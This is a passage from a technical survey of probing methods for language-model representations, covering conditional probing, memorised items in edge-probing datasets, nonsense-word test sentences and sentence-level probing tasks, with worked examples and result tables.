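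The result for each representation is a curve of information gained against the number of training examples. In English part-of-speech tagging, random static embeddings started far below fastText and came close to it with enough examples, as the theory predicts, since both identify the same words. ALBERT was ahead of BERT and RoBERTa in English, while multilingual BERT and fastText were about equal in Basque, Marathi and Turkish. With very few examples, the contextual vectors gave negative information on English relations, while fastText gave positive information. Kunz and Kuhlmann had similarly found that static embeddings work better with little data. A gain measured with one training set can therefore change sign with more labels.

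### Usable information

A different way to make information depend on the probe is to limit which probes count. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The entropy relative to that family, H_V(Y | R), is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach from R. The usable information is the reduction from knowing R:

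I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. This ensures that usable information is never negative.

A vector can contain information that a linear probe cannot use. Suppose a vector has two independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is "noun" when they match and "verb" when they differ. The vector determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the features, and neither feature alone predicts the label, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two features, a linear probe can read the label from the product, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional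 and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

Usable information is better suited than mutual information to comparing layers, because the network's processing can increase usable information but cannot increase mutual information. However, every result depends on V, so zero bits for linear probes does not imply zero bits for probes with a hidden layer.

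### Giving the probe the word as well

A representation and a baseline can be right on different words, and measuring usable information does not by itself solve this problem. If B is the baseline vector, such as the word's static embedding, the ordinary comparison measures I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y). This difference penalizes a layer for making the word harder to identify, even if the layer adds information about the context.

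Hewitt and colleagues extended usable information to several inputs so that they could hold the baseline fixed:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

They call the procedure conditional probing.

1. Train a probe on [B; R], the baseline vector and the contextual vector joined end to end.
2. Train another on [B; 0], where zeros replace the contextual vector.
3. Measure both cross-entropies on held-out data and subtract the result for [B; R] from the result for [B; 0].

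This example uses the same 1,000 tokens of "dog", "eat" and "run", with a hypothetical contextual vector containing a single number that summarises the previous word. The number is +1 after words that usually precede nouns, −1 after words that usually precede verbs, and 0 at the start of a sentence. We assume that the previous word always indicates the correct part of speech, and that 100 uses of "dog" and 100 of "eat" begin a sentence. The table shows the expected number of correct predictions.

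| Test tokens | Number | Word alone | Contextual vector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "eat" within a sentence | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| "dog" and "eat" at the start | 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| "run" | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy in bits | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The word and the vector tie in both accuracy and bits, so the ordinary comparison gives zero. Conditional probing gives 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 bits, which is the uncertainty about "run". A linear probe can combine the word and the vector by scoring "dog" as +1, "eat" as −1 and "run" as 0, adding the number from the contextual vector, and answering "noun" when the sum is positive. Larger weights bring its cross-entropy as close to zero as desired.

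A score below the baseline can also mean that a representation adds nothing to it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used conditional probing on a transformer trained on moves in Othello, a board game in which discs change colour. The baseline recorded who had placed each disc but not later colour changes. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty scored 76.8% on the baseline, 74.5% on the model's vectors, and 76.7% on both together. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the corresponding scores were 80.8%, 98.6% and 98.9%. For the black and white labels, the two separate scores could not have ruled out a hidden contribution like the one in the table above, but the combined score makes a linearly readable one unlikely.

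### The layers of RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues applied both comparisons to ELMo and to RoBERTa, which has a static layer 0 and twelve contextual layers. They trained linear probes for grammatical relations, named entities, sentiment and two sets of part-of-speech labels, with layer 0 as the baseline. The table shows how many bits of information selected RoBERTa layers add to this baseline, calculated from the cross-entropies in the paper.

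| Layer | Part of speech (17 labels), ordinary | Part of speech (17 labels), conditional | Relations, ordinary | Relations, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

Part-of-speech information falls by 20% between layers 4 and 12 in the ordinary comparison, but by only 3% in the conditional one. Most of the apparent loss is therefore information that the word already provides. The information RoBERTa adds about a word's use in its sentence remains almost fully readable in the last layer, which contradicts the usual view that part-of-speech information fades with depth.

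The correction is smaller for grammatical relations, where it reduces the fall from 14% to 10%. In ELMo, it reduces the first contextual layer's lead over the second on relations from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. Conditioning on layer 0 does not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment. The fading of word identity thus distorts layer comparisons most on the task where the word is the strongest clue.

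The same distortion probably affects newer models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that a linear probe identifies the current token best in the earliest layers. Its accuracy then drops, partly recovers in later layers, and drops again near the output. Because this accuracy varies, an ordinary comparison would penalise the layers by different amounts.

### Sources of error in conditional probing

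More input should never raise the cross-entropy of the best probe in a family, but it sometimes does in these experiments. For sentiment, adding layer 0 to RoBERTa's layer 4 raises the probe's cross-entropy from 0.545 to 0.549 bits. For named entities, adding layer 0 to layer 8 raises the cross-entropy from 0.168 to 0.171 bits. Differences of a few thousandths of a bit are therefore within the method's error, and the conditional decline of 0.007 bits in part-of-speech information is not much larger. Xu and colleagues proved bounds on the error of such estimates. These bounds typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples and are wider for more complex families of probes, which can overfit.

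A more basic problem is that conditional usable information does not have to come from context. Suppose a word's static embedding determines its label, but only through a product of two features, as in the example above. A linear probe on layer 0 cannot read the label. If layer 1 computes the product, conditional probing counts this as new information, although the layer has only transformed information already in the word. If both probes were expressive enough, the gain over the word type would be zero. A one-hot baseline avoids the problem for words in the training data, because a linear probe can learn separate label probabilities for each type. But it gives no information about unseen words, so anything the contextual vector reveals about their labels would count as a gain, even if it came from the word itself. Comparing results from one-hot and static baselines helps show how much each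 problem matters.

Neither measure is directly comparable across datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and then tested them on noisier data. With linear probes, the conditional gain for one quantity, as a share of its variance, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most a linear probe could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model's vectors therefore contained about 95% of the available gain on both datasets, so the lower conditional gain doesn't show that the representation was worse.

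Garg recommends reporting a gain along with the largest gain the full input could provide. That maximum is unknown for natural language, but it cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains once the word is known. BERT's part-of-speech gain over fastText is more than ten times larger in Korean than in Czech. But fastText also leaves more than five times as much uncertainty in Korean (0.60 bits) as in Czech (0.11 bits), so much of the contrast may reflect how ambiguous the words are in each dataset.

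## Taking the word cue out of the test data

A researcher can also change the test data so that remembering words no longer helps the probe, whereas the methods so far only compare the probe's score with what the word explains. One way is to delete test items that also occur in the training data. Another is to keep each sentence's grammar but replace its words with invented or unrelated ones.

### Edge probing and repeated items

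Edge probing extends probing from single words to spans (longer stretches of text) and pairs of spans. In named entity recognition, for example, the probe labels the span "Barack Obama" as a person. In semantic role labelling, it receives a verb and a phrase, such as "spilled" and "the waiter", and has to label the waiter as the one who did the spilling. In relation classification, it identifies the relation between two nouns. The probe receives only the vectors of these spans.

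Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for ten edge probing tasks. They suspected that a probe could do well on many of these datasets by memorising, because the same items appear in both the training and test data. They used three rules to measure this.

- The exact rule covers a test item if it occurs in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always an organisation in training, a probe can simply remember that.
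- The frequency rule also allows items with several training labels. It guesses a label according to how often each one occurs with the item.
- The uniform rule ignores these frequencies and gives every label the same chance.

The table gives the percentage of test items that each rule covers, for six of the datasets.

| Task | Item | Exact | Frequency | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | word | 97.11 | 42.03 | 52.62 |
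| Phrase chunking | word | 89.89 | 57.72 | 33.88 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | span | 86.87 | 28.15 | 67.93 |
| Grammatical relations (Penn Treebank) | pair of words | 62.17 | 12.50 | 51.81 |
| Semantic roles | pair of spans | 32.07 | 6.98 | 26.76 |
| Relation classification | pair of spans | 3.35 | 0.11 | 3.30 |

The exact rule covers nearly all of the part-of-speech data, because single words recur often, but almost none of the relation data, because the same pair of phrases rarely appears twice.

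### What the three columns can mean

By the definitions above, the frequency rule cannot score below the exact rule. If "Google" has only one label in the training data, a guess based on label frequencies always produces that label, so the frequency rule should cover everything the exact rule covers. Yet the frequency rule scores lower on all 17 datasets. The published paper has the same definitions and figures as the preprint, so the discrepancy appears in both.

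The 97.11% figure does not fit its definition either. By Jurafsky and Martin's figures, words with a single tag make up only about 45% of the running text in the *Wall Street Journal* corpus. And 97.11% cannot be the accuracy of a lookup table, which is only about 92% on that corpus.

Most of the figures fit a different reading, in which the exact column gives the share of test items that occur anywhere in the training data. The frequency column would then give the share that have several training labels and that the frequency rule gets right. The uniform column would give the share that a random choice among the item's own training labels gets right. In relation classification, the three percentages correspond to about 91, 3 and 90 of the 2,717 test items. This reading can produce those counts if 88 of the 91 repeated pairs have one training label and the other three have two. The frequency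 rule can then be right on those three, and a random choice would be right on the 88 and on one or two of the other three.

This is an inference from the numbers. It fits one pronoun dataset less well unless the frequency rule counts ties as failures, because 29% of that dataset's items are repeats but the rule covers only 0.21%. On any plausible reading, 97.11% measures how much the training and test data overlap, so it is not a baseline for a probe's accuracy.

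### Accuracy after filtering

Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained probes on the top layer of BERT and RoBERTa, and on copies of both with random weights. They removed the test items covered by each rule and tested the same probes on the rest. The next table shows the percentage drop in accuracy after they removed the items covered by the exact rule.

| Task | Linear probe, BERT | Linear probe, untrained BERT | Hidden-layer probe, BERT | Hidden-layer probe, untrained BERT |
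|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 13.88 | 62.46 | 13.17 | 41.06 |
| Phrase chunking | 12.03 | 25.47 | 10.36 | 32.40 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 9.16 | 34.47 | 10.67 | 32.56 |
| Grammatical relations (Penn Treebank) | 9.23 | 36.12 | 6.76 | 32.28 |
| Semantic roles | 7.47 | 12.77 | 5.15 | 14.63 |
| Relation classification | 1.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

On most tasks, the probe loses far more accuracy with the untrained encoder than with BERT. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that probes depend heavily on memorised items when the encoder is untrained, and much less when it is trained. This helps explain why probes on untrained encoders score so well on ordinary test sets, as they did in Zhang and Bowman's experiments.

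The filtered result is weaker evidence about context. If the exact rule removes every repeated word, only about 1,640 of the 56,684 part-of-speech items remain, and none of those words appeared in the probe's training data. An untrained encoder gives a new word a random vector, whereas BERT's static embeddings place it near similar words. A probe on those embeddings could therefore also stay accurate after filtering, without using the sentence at all. The experiment doesn't include such a probe, so it cannot separate the information BERT stores about a word from the information it derives from context.

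The filter may discard the most informative items. Ambiguous words such as "run" and "back" are common, so they almost certainly occur in the training data. Under the reading above, the exact filter removes all of them and leaves mostly rare words, many of which probably have only one tag.

The filter leaves much of the word cue in place when test items are pairs of words. It deletes the pair "the" and "dog" if that pair occurs in training, but it keeps "the" with a new noun, and the probe can still label the relation from "the" alone. The 36.12% drop for grammatical relations therefore reflects memorised pairs, and a probe that memorised single words could keep some of its advantage.

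Filtering can also change a comparison between two trained models. Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* that edge probing scores barely changed when they trained a model further to answer questions. Other researchers had concluded from similar results that such training leaves a model's linguistic knowledge unchanged. After Ray Choudhury's team corrected the bias in the datasets, the scores improved as the team had expected.

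### Does filtering replace description-length probes?

Voita and Titov proposed description length partly because trained and untrained encoders can reach similar accuracies. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Besides their pruning method, they proposed a version that sends the labels in blocks. The first block has no probe to help it. For each later block, both sides train a probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the message:

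L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ P_i(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and P_i is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next block.

Suppose there are 1,000 words and two possible labels. The first 100 labels take one bit each to encode. With encoder A, the next 300 take 0.4 bits each and the last 600 take 0.2 each, for a total of 100 + 120 + 120 = 340 bits. With encoder B, the next 300 take 0.9 bits each and the last 600 again take 0.2, for a total of 490 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the one on encoder A needed fewer examples.

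Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that these methods are not strictly necessary. They say trained and untrained encoders score alike mainly because the datasets are biased, and that a plain linear probe shows the difference once the biased items are removed. They add that description-length probes are not inherently better at testing what an encoder has learned.

This is convincing for parts of speech, because the early blocks contain many words that the probe has not yet seen. The probe therefore needs much the same ability to achieve a short description as to score well on filtered data. Both methods should favour BERT over an untrained copy, and filtering is simpler.

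The argument does not hold for all 17 datasets. Only 3.35% of the relation classification items are repeats, so there is little to filter, and the linear probe loses slightly more accuracy with BERT than with the untrained copy. The probe also loses more with BERT (6.49%) than with the untrained copy (4.77%) when deciding whether one word depends on another in Penn Treebank sentences, so filtering narrows the gap between them.

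Filtering tests whether a probe can do without repeated items, so it is a sensible way to check a suspiciously strong untrained encoder. Description length is suited to measuring how easily a probe can read a property, because it accounts for how much data or how complex a probe is needed. It is also useful for comparing two layers of the same trained model.

### Sentences with invented words

Deleting repeated items leaves ordinary sentences, whose word meanings still give clues to the grammar. In "I enjoyed your presentations very much", a probe could link "enjoyed" to "presentations" because presentations are the kind of thing people enjoy. To remove these clues, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences where they had replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words but kept the grammatical words and endings.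 The example becomes "I povicated your briticists very much". They call these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

The invented vocabulary has 1,361 word forms that look like plausible English. Each one replaces a word with the same detailed part of speech, so the sentence's grammatical tree doesn't change. The researchers trained their probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank and tested them on the original and invented-word versions of 1,398 others.

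Both probes try to recover the distance between words in the tree. In the example, "your" is three steps from "I": up to "presentations", on to "enjoyed", and then to "I". The structural probe learns a matrix B so that

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

is close to the number of steps between words i and j, where h_i and h_j are their vectors. Its score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of function, but its training rewards it for getting the tree right. Its score is the percentage of the tree's links that it finds.

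Two of the baselines ignore the words. One links every word to its neighbour. The other stores the most typical tree for each sentence length, so it is the tree equivalent of a position-only table. Each of these two baselines gets the same score on both test sets, because the sets differ only in their words. The remaining baselines are probes on static embeddings that also encode each word's position.

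With the perceptron probe, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa scored an average of 15.4 points lower on the invented words. All three stayed ahead of the baselines, and BERT still led static fastText embeddings with position information by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, however, BERT's lead over the typical tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

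Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning and that researchers should not cite such probes as evidence about syntax. They make no claim about whether BERT itself encodes syntax, because the drop may come from a weakness in the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on invented words, but Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough of these words.

They also point out that recovering an unlabelled, undirected tree is a modest achievement. A five-word sentence has only 5³ = 125 such trees. Adding directions and the 36 Universal Dependencies relation labels raises the number to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion.

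The 15.4-point drop is hard to attribute to meaning alone, because inventing a word changes several things at once. A model has learned that "presentations" is a noun, but it has to infer this for "briticists" from the ending and the neighbouring words. The tokenizer is also likely to break an invented word into more pieces, and the probes receive only the vector of the first piece. In a left-to-right model, that vector lacks information about the word's ending, which may partly explain why GPT-2 did so badly. The design holds the trees constant but cannot separate the effect of losing word cues from the effect of input unlike the models' training data.

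### Real words in unrelated sentences

Replacing words with other real words avoids some of these problems. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) recorded the part of speech of every word in the Penn Treebank, its relation to its parent and the relations of the words that depend on it. They then replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that had the same three properties elsewhere. With two thirds replaced, a sentence about a publishing executive becomes "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group".

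They probed for constituents, the nested phrases that make up a sentence. In the first task, the probe receives the vectors of two words and predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains both, such as a noun phrase or a whole clause. In the second, it predicts whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, or forms one by itself. In a harder version of the second task, it also predicts the type of phrase. They also combined the predictions of three linear probes to rebuild the sentence's whole tree of phrases.

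They trained some of their probes on altered text and tested them on the original sentences. The table gives the results for RoBERTa. The first three score columns are accuracies in percent, and the last is F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the probe finds.

| Training text | Test text | Smallest shared phrase | Phrase boundaries | Boundaries and type | Whole tree (F1) |
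|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 82.8 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 82.6 |
| One third replaced | Original | 81.1 | 95.3 | 90.5 | 80.9 |
| One third replaced | One third replaced | 79.7 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 77.8 |
| Two thirds replaced | Original | 79.3 | 94.5 | 89.3 | 78.3 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 77.4 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 72.8 |

Comparing the rows splits the loss into two parts. For the smallest shared phrase, accuracy falls from 82.8% to 77.4% when the researchers replace two thirds of the words in both the training and test sets. A probe trained on the altered text scores 79.3% on the original sentences, so 3.5 points of the loss occur even when the test sentences are natural. Some of that loss is probably due to clues the probe could no longer learn, and some may be due to the mismatch between altered training vectors and natural test vectors. The other 1.9 points appear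 only when the test sentences are altered too. For whole trees, the two parts are 4.3 and 5.5 points.

Arps and colleagues give two possible reasons for the second part. The probes may still rely partly on meaning, or some of the altered sentences may be ungrammatical. For example, one contains "did rejected".

Their untrained encoder, which keeps BERT's trained static embeddings under random layers, also loses accuracy on the altered text. Its accuracy on the smallest shared phrase falls from 59.4% to 54.3%, almost as much as RoBERTa's. On phrase boundaries and types, it loses 7.9 points and RoBERTa loses 4.1. Most of RoBERTa's loss on these tasks may therefore come from altered text being harder for any probe. On whole trees, however, RoBERTa loses more than the untrained encoder, 9.8 points compared with 6.7.

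The size of the loss also depends on the amount of training data. In the preprint, Arps and colleagues trained on a sample of 100,000 word pairs and tested on a small set of short sentences. Accuracy on the smallest shared phrase fell from 84.4% on the original text to 73.7% on the altered text, about twice the drop in the published version, which uses the full training set. The gap between original and altered text also shrank as they increased the training set from 10,000 to 38,000 sentences.

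### Which word cue the replacements remove

The replacement word still predicts its own label, because a determiner is replaced with another determiner, and a verb's subject with a noun that has been a subject elsewhere. A lookup table from words to parts of speech would probably do about as well on the altered text as on the original. The replacements remove the associations between words, such as the one between "enjoyed" and "presentations". Invented words also remove what the model and the probe have learned about each word, apart from its ending.

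In a separate experiment on the original text, Arps and colleagues measured how much a single word contributes. For 66.5% of word pairs, a probe given only the left word's vector correctly named the smallest phrase containing both words. A probe given only the right word's vector was correct for 40.8%, and always answering "clause" would be correct for about 39%. The left word helps more because English phrases tend to branch to the right, so it is usually closer to the top of the shared phrase. The vectors come from RoBERTa's contextual layers, so the 66.5% reflects context as well as word identity. Giving the probe both vectors removes about half of the errors made with the left word alone.

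How the two vectors are combined also matters. Joining them end to end gives 82.8%, but averaging them gives 63.9%, which is worse than using the left word alone. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the two spans in all their pair tasks, so their probes may have missed information the encoders contain about pairs.

Arps and colleagues also ranked neurons using Dalvi and colleagues' linguistic correlation analysis. For phrase boundaries, the top 10% of neurons in the original text and the top 10% in the text with two thirds replaced overlapped by only 20.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that different neurons capture syntax and meaning. However, the rankings from the two altered versions overlapped by only 26.6%, although both should favour syntax. An unstable ranking would explain both figures, and we would expect instability if many sets of neurons work equally well.

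### Grammatical nonsense in five languages

To reduce the risk of ungrammatical sentences, *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) replaces only nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and adds rules for each language. If "bicycle" replaces "apple", "an" becomes "a". Annotators judged between 73% and 87% of the new sentences grammatical in German, English and French, compared with 0% to 36% for an older method that matches only parts of speech and word forms. The samples were small, with 30 sentences for French and 39 for English.

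The researchers trained probes on ordinary sentences to predict each word's parent and its relation to that parent. They tested multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right. The table gives the percentage of words in ordinary sentences for which the probe predicted both correctly, and how many percentage points that figure dropped on nonsense sentences.

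| Language | BERT, ordinary | BERT, loss | mGPT, ordinary | mGPT, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 | 53.4 | 13.5 |
| English | 67.9 | 4.1 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 6.7 |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 8.1 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

Even on nonsense sentences, every probe still scored at least 15.9 points higher than the baselines, which included BERT's static embeddings and two networks with random weights. The probes therefore use considerable contextual information that does not depend on familiar combinations of words.

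The English results come from the treebank that Maudslay and Cotterell also used, and both studies trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on nonsense. In the 2023 study, the share of words with the correct parent fell by 3.8 points for multilingual BERT and by 3.6 for both RoBERTa and GPT-2. In Maudslay and Cotterell's test, which used invented words, the comparable score fell by 15.4 points. The probes and model sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that scrambled meaning accounts for only a small part of the drop on Jabberwocky sentences. The rest more likely comes from words the models have never seen.

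If strangeness alone caused the remaining loss, probes should lose more accuracy on models that assign the nonsense sentences a larger drop in probability. Arps and colleagues measured this drop by comparing each nonsense sentence with its original. Among the multilingual models, the drop is larger for mGPT than for BERT, and mGPT's probes lose more accuracy. Among the English models, the drop is larger for RoBERTa than for GPT-2, but RoBERTa's probe loses slightly less accuracy, 4.0 points against 4.6. BERT and RoBERTa compute these probabilities differently from the GPT models, so this is only weak evidence against strangeness as the main cause.

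The probes did worse on nonsense text when the researchers chose replacement words by part of speech alone than when they also respected grammatical relations. Matching only the part of speech can leave a verb that needs an object without one, so part of the loss on such data seems to come from broken grammar.

The multilingual probes lost less accuracy on the name of the relation than on the choice of parent (2.3 versus 3.8 points for BERT in English). Static embeddings also predict relation names comparatively well. Each replacement word occurs in the same relation elsewhere in the treebank, so replacing words this way preserves the link between a word and its usual relation. A single-token baseline computed on the nonsense sentences would show how much of the probes' remaining accuracy that link could explain.

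## Single cues in whole sentences: tense, number, length and position

A single-token baseline for a sentence-level label such as tense needs a rule for choosing which word to use. A 20-word sentence offers 20 possible cues, most of them useless. If a researcher tries many rules and reports the one that does best on the test data, part of its score will be luck.

### Choosing the cue on training data

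Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 worthless rules, each with an independent 50% chance of being right on any sentence. The best will still score about 61% on 200 test sentences, about 55% on 1,000 and just under 52% on 10,000. Reporting such a score makes the baseline look too strong and the probe's margin too small. The following procedure avoids this by choosing the rule without using the test labels.

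1. List the candidate rules in advance, for example "use the first word", "use the last word" and "use the word with the most lopsided label counts".
2. Set aside part of the training data for validation. If the training and test sets have no verbs in common, keep the verbs in these two parts separate as well.
3. For each rule, count labels in the rest of the training data and store the most frequent label of each word.
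4. Score every rule on the validation part and keep the best one.
5. Recount the labels on all the training data, and score the chosen rule on the test set once.

Wang and colleagues fixed the cue's position in advance, so they did not need to compare rules. Their probe takes the language model Pythia-410M's vector for the last token before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The baseline makes the same prediction from that token's identity, using label counts from the training data. On 5,998 test sentences whose openings never occur in the training set, the baseline scores 84.7%, compared with 66.9% for always answering "plural". The probe reaches about 93%, which closes 54% of the gap between the single-token baseline and perfect accuracy.

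A baseline of 84.7% is surprisingly high, because these sentences are meant to be difficult. Each has between one and four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". Matching the verb to the nearest noun would give the wrong answer, but a table trained on such sentences can learn the reverse rule, that a singular noun just before the verb predicts a plural verb. This probably explains much of the baseline's accuracy, and the probe could have learned the same rule.

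### Ten tasks for sentence vectors

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018) introduced the best-known set of sentence-level probing tasks. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and labelled them with an automatic parser where necessary. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences.

Two tasks test surface properties of the sentence: its length, in six ranges, and which of 1,000 medium-frequency words it contains. Three test syntax, requiring the probe to detect whether two neighbouring words have swapped places, estimate the depth of the sentence's tree, or name the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree. In the other five, the probe must identify the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject, the number of its object, whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original, or whether two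 joined clauses have swapped places.

The researchers compared their encoders with several simple baselines. One uses only the sentence's length, which makes it in effect a position-only baseline, since the length is the position of the last word. The others combine evidence from many words. One is a naive Bayes classifier over individual words, another also uses pairs of adjacent words, and the last trains a probe on the average of the words' fastText embeddings.

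The table gives accuracies in percent. Both encoders are bidirectional LSTMs that start from the same fastText embeddings and keep the largest value of each dimension across the words. One has random weights, and the other was trained to translate English into French. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of the highest reasonable score.

| Task | Majority label | Length | Words | Words and pairs | Averaged vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder | Estimated limit |
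|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top phrases | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
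| Subject number | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Replaced word | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Swapped clauses | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

On tense, the translation encoder scores 89.5%, only 0.4 points above the averaged vectors, which ignore word order. With a linear probe, both score 87.8%. The encoder's tense accuracy is therefore no evidence that it can tell the main verb from other verbs. On both subject and object number, it achieves about 46% of the possible improvement over the averaged vectors, whereas the untrained encoder achieves 21% on subject number and 10% on object number.

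Length is a useful baseline even for tasks that seem unrelated to it. It predicts tense with 56.5% accuracy, perhaps because past and present sentences in novels tend to differ in length. Deep trees usually belong to long sentences, but Conneau and colleagues sampled the tree-depth sentences to break this link. They succeeded, since length predicts tree depth with 18.1% accuracy, barely above the 17.9% from always guessing the most common label.

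The naive Bayes score of 38.0% on replaced words is well below chance, possibly because the researchers split the data so that no word serves as a replacement in both the training and test sets. A word that was a replacement in training can therefore appear in a test sentence only as an ordinary word, and a classifier that has learned to treat it as a sign of replacement will be wrong. Reversing every answer would give 62%, but knowing to do that would require seeing the test labels.

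The estimated limits are rough. For tense and number, each is the share of 200 sentences that the parser labelled correctly, so a figure of 85% has a margin of error of about five points. Conneau and colleagues write that a healthy gap separates the best baseline from these limits on every task except length and word content. On tense, however, the averaged vectors score four points above the limit. A classifier can also exceed a limit by learning the parser's systematic mistakes.

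### When most of the verbs agree

Conneau and colleagues made sure that no verb form carrying the tense label appears in both the training and test sets, and did the same for nouns in the number tasks. A probe therefore can't succeed by memorizing the main verb. But other words in the sentence often carry the same information. In "She sat down and said that he had left", every verb is in the past tense, so a classifier can predict the label without identifying the main verb. The words that naive Bayes associates most with the past are other verbs, such as "sensed", "lied" and "announced".

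The researchers found that in 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The figure is 75.9% for subject number and 78.7% for object number. Static embeddings encode a word's tense or number, so the average of a sentence's embeddings indicates which value is more common.

These percentages are the scores of a rule that counts verbs or nouns and answers with the majority tense or number. On tense, the rule would beat every encoder in the study, the best of which scores 91.5%. On subject number, it would fail on 24.1% of the sentences. The translation encoder's probe scores 90.3%, so even if all its errors were on those sentences, it would get about 60% of them right. The same calculation gives a minimum of 49% for object number and zero for tense.

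The averaged vectors must be right on at least 26% of the misleading subject sentences, so noun counts are not the only order-free cue. Verb forms are probably another, because "was" and "were" often reveal the subject's number. A probe's accuracy on the misleading sentences is better evidence than its overall score, but it still needs to be compared with the averaged vectors' accuracy on the same sentences.

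In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) measured how much these three tasks depend on pre-trained word embeddings. They trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, starting from either pre-trained or random embeddings. The table gives probe accuracies in percent for two of these encoders.

| Encoder | Starting embeddings | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
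|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | Pre-trained | 83.7 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| | Random | 60.1 | 67.0 | 64.7 |
| LSTM, averaged output | Pre-trained | 82.5 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| | Random | 61.4 | 67.7 | 63.9 |

Replacing pre-trained embeddings with random ones removes about two thirds of the LSTM's gain over chance on the tense task. With pre-trained embeddings, the sum of the word vectors beats all three LSTM encoders in the study on every task, so most of the information the probe uses was already in the words before encoding.

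Ravichander and colleagues also trained encoders on sentence pairs that were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. Probes still recovered tense from the averaged LSTM with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that an encoder's training task requires tense.

### Saliency scores for a sentence probe

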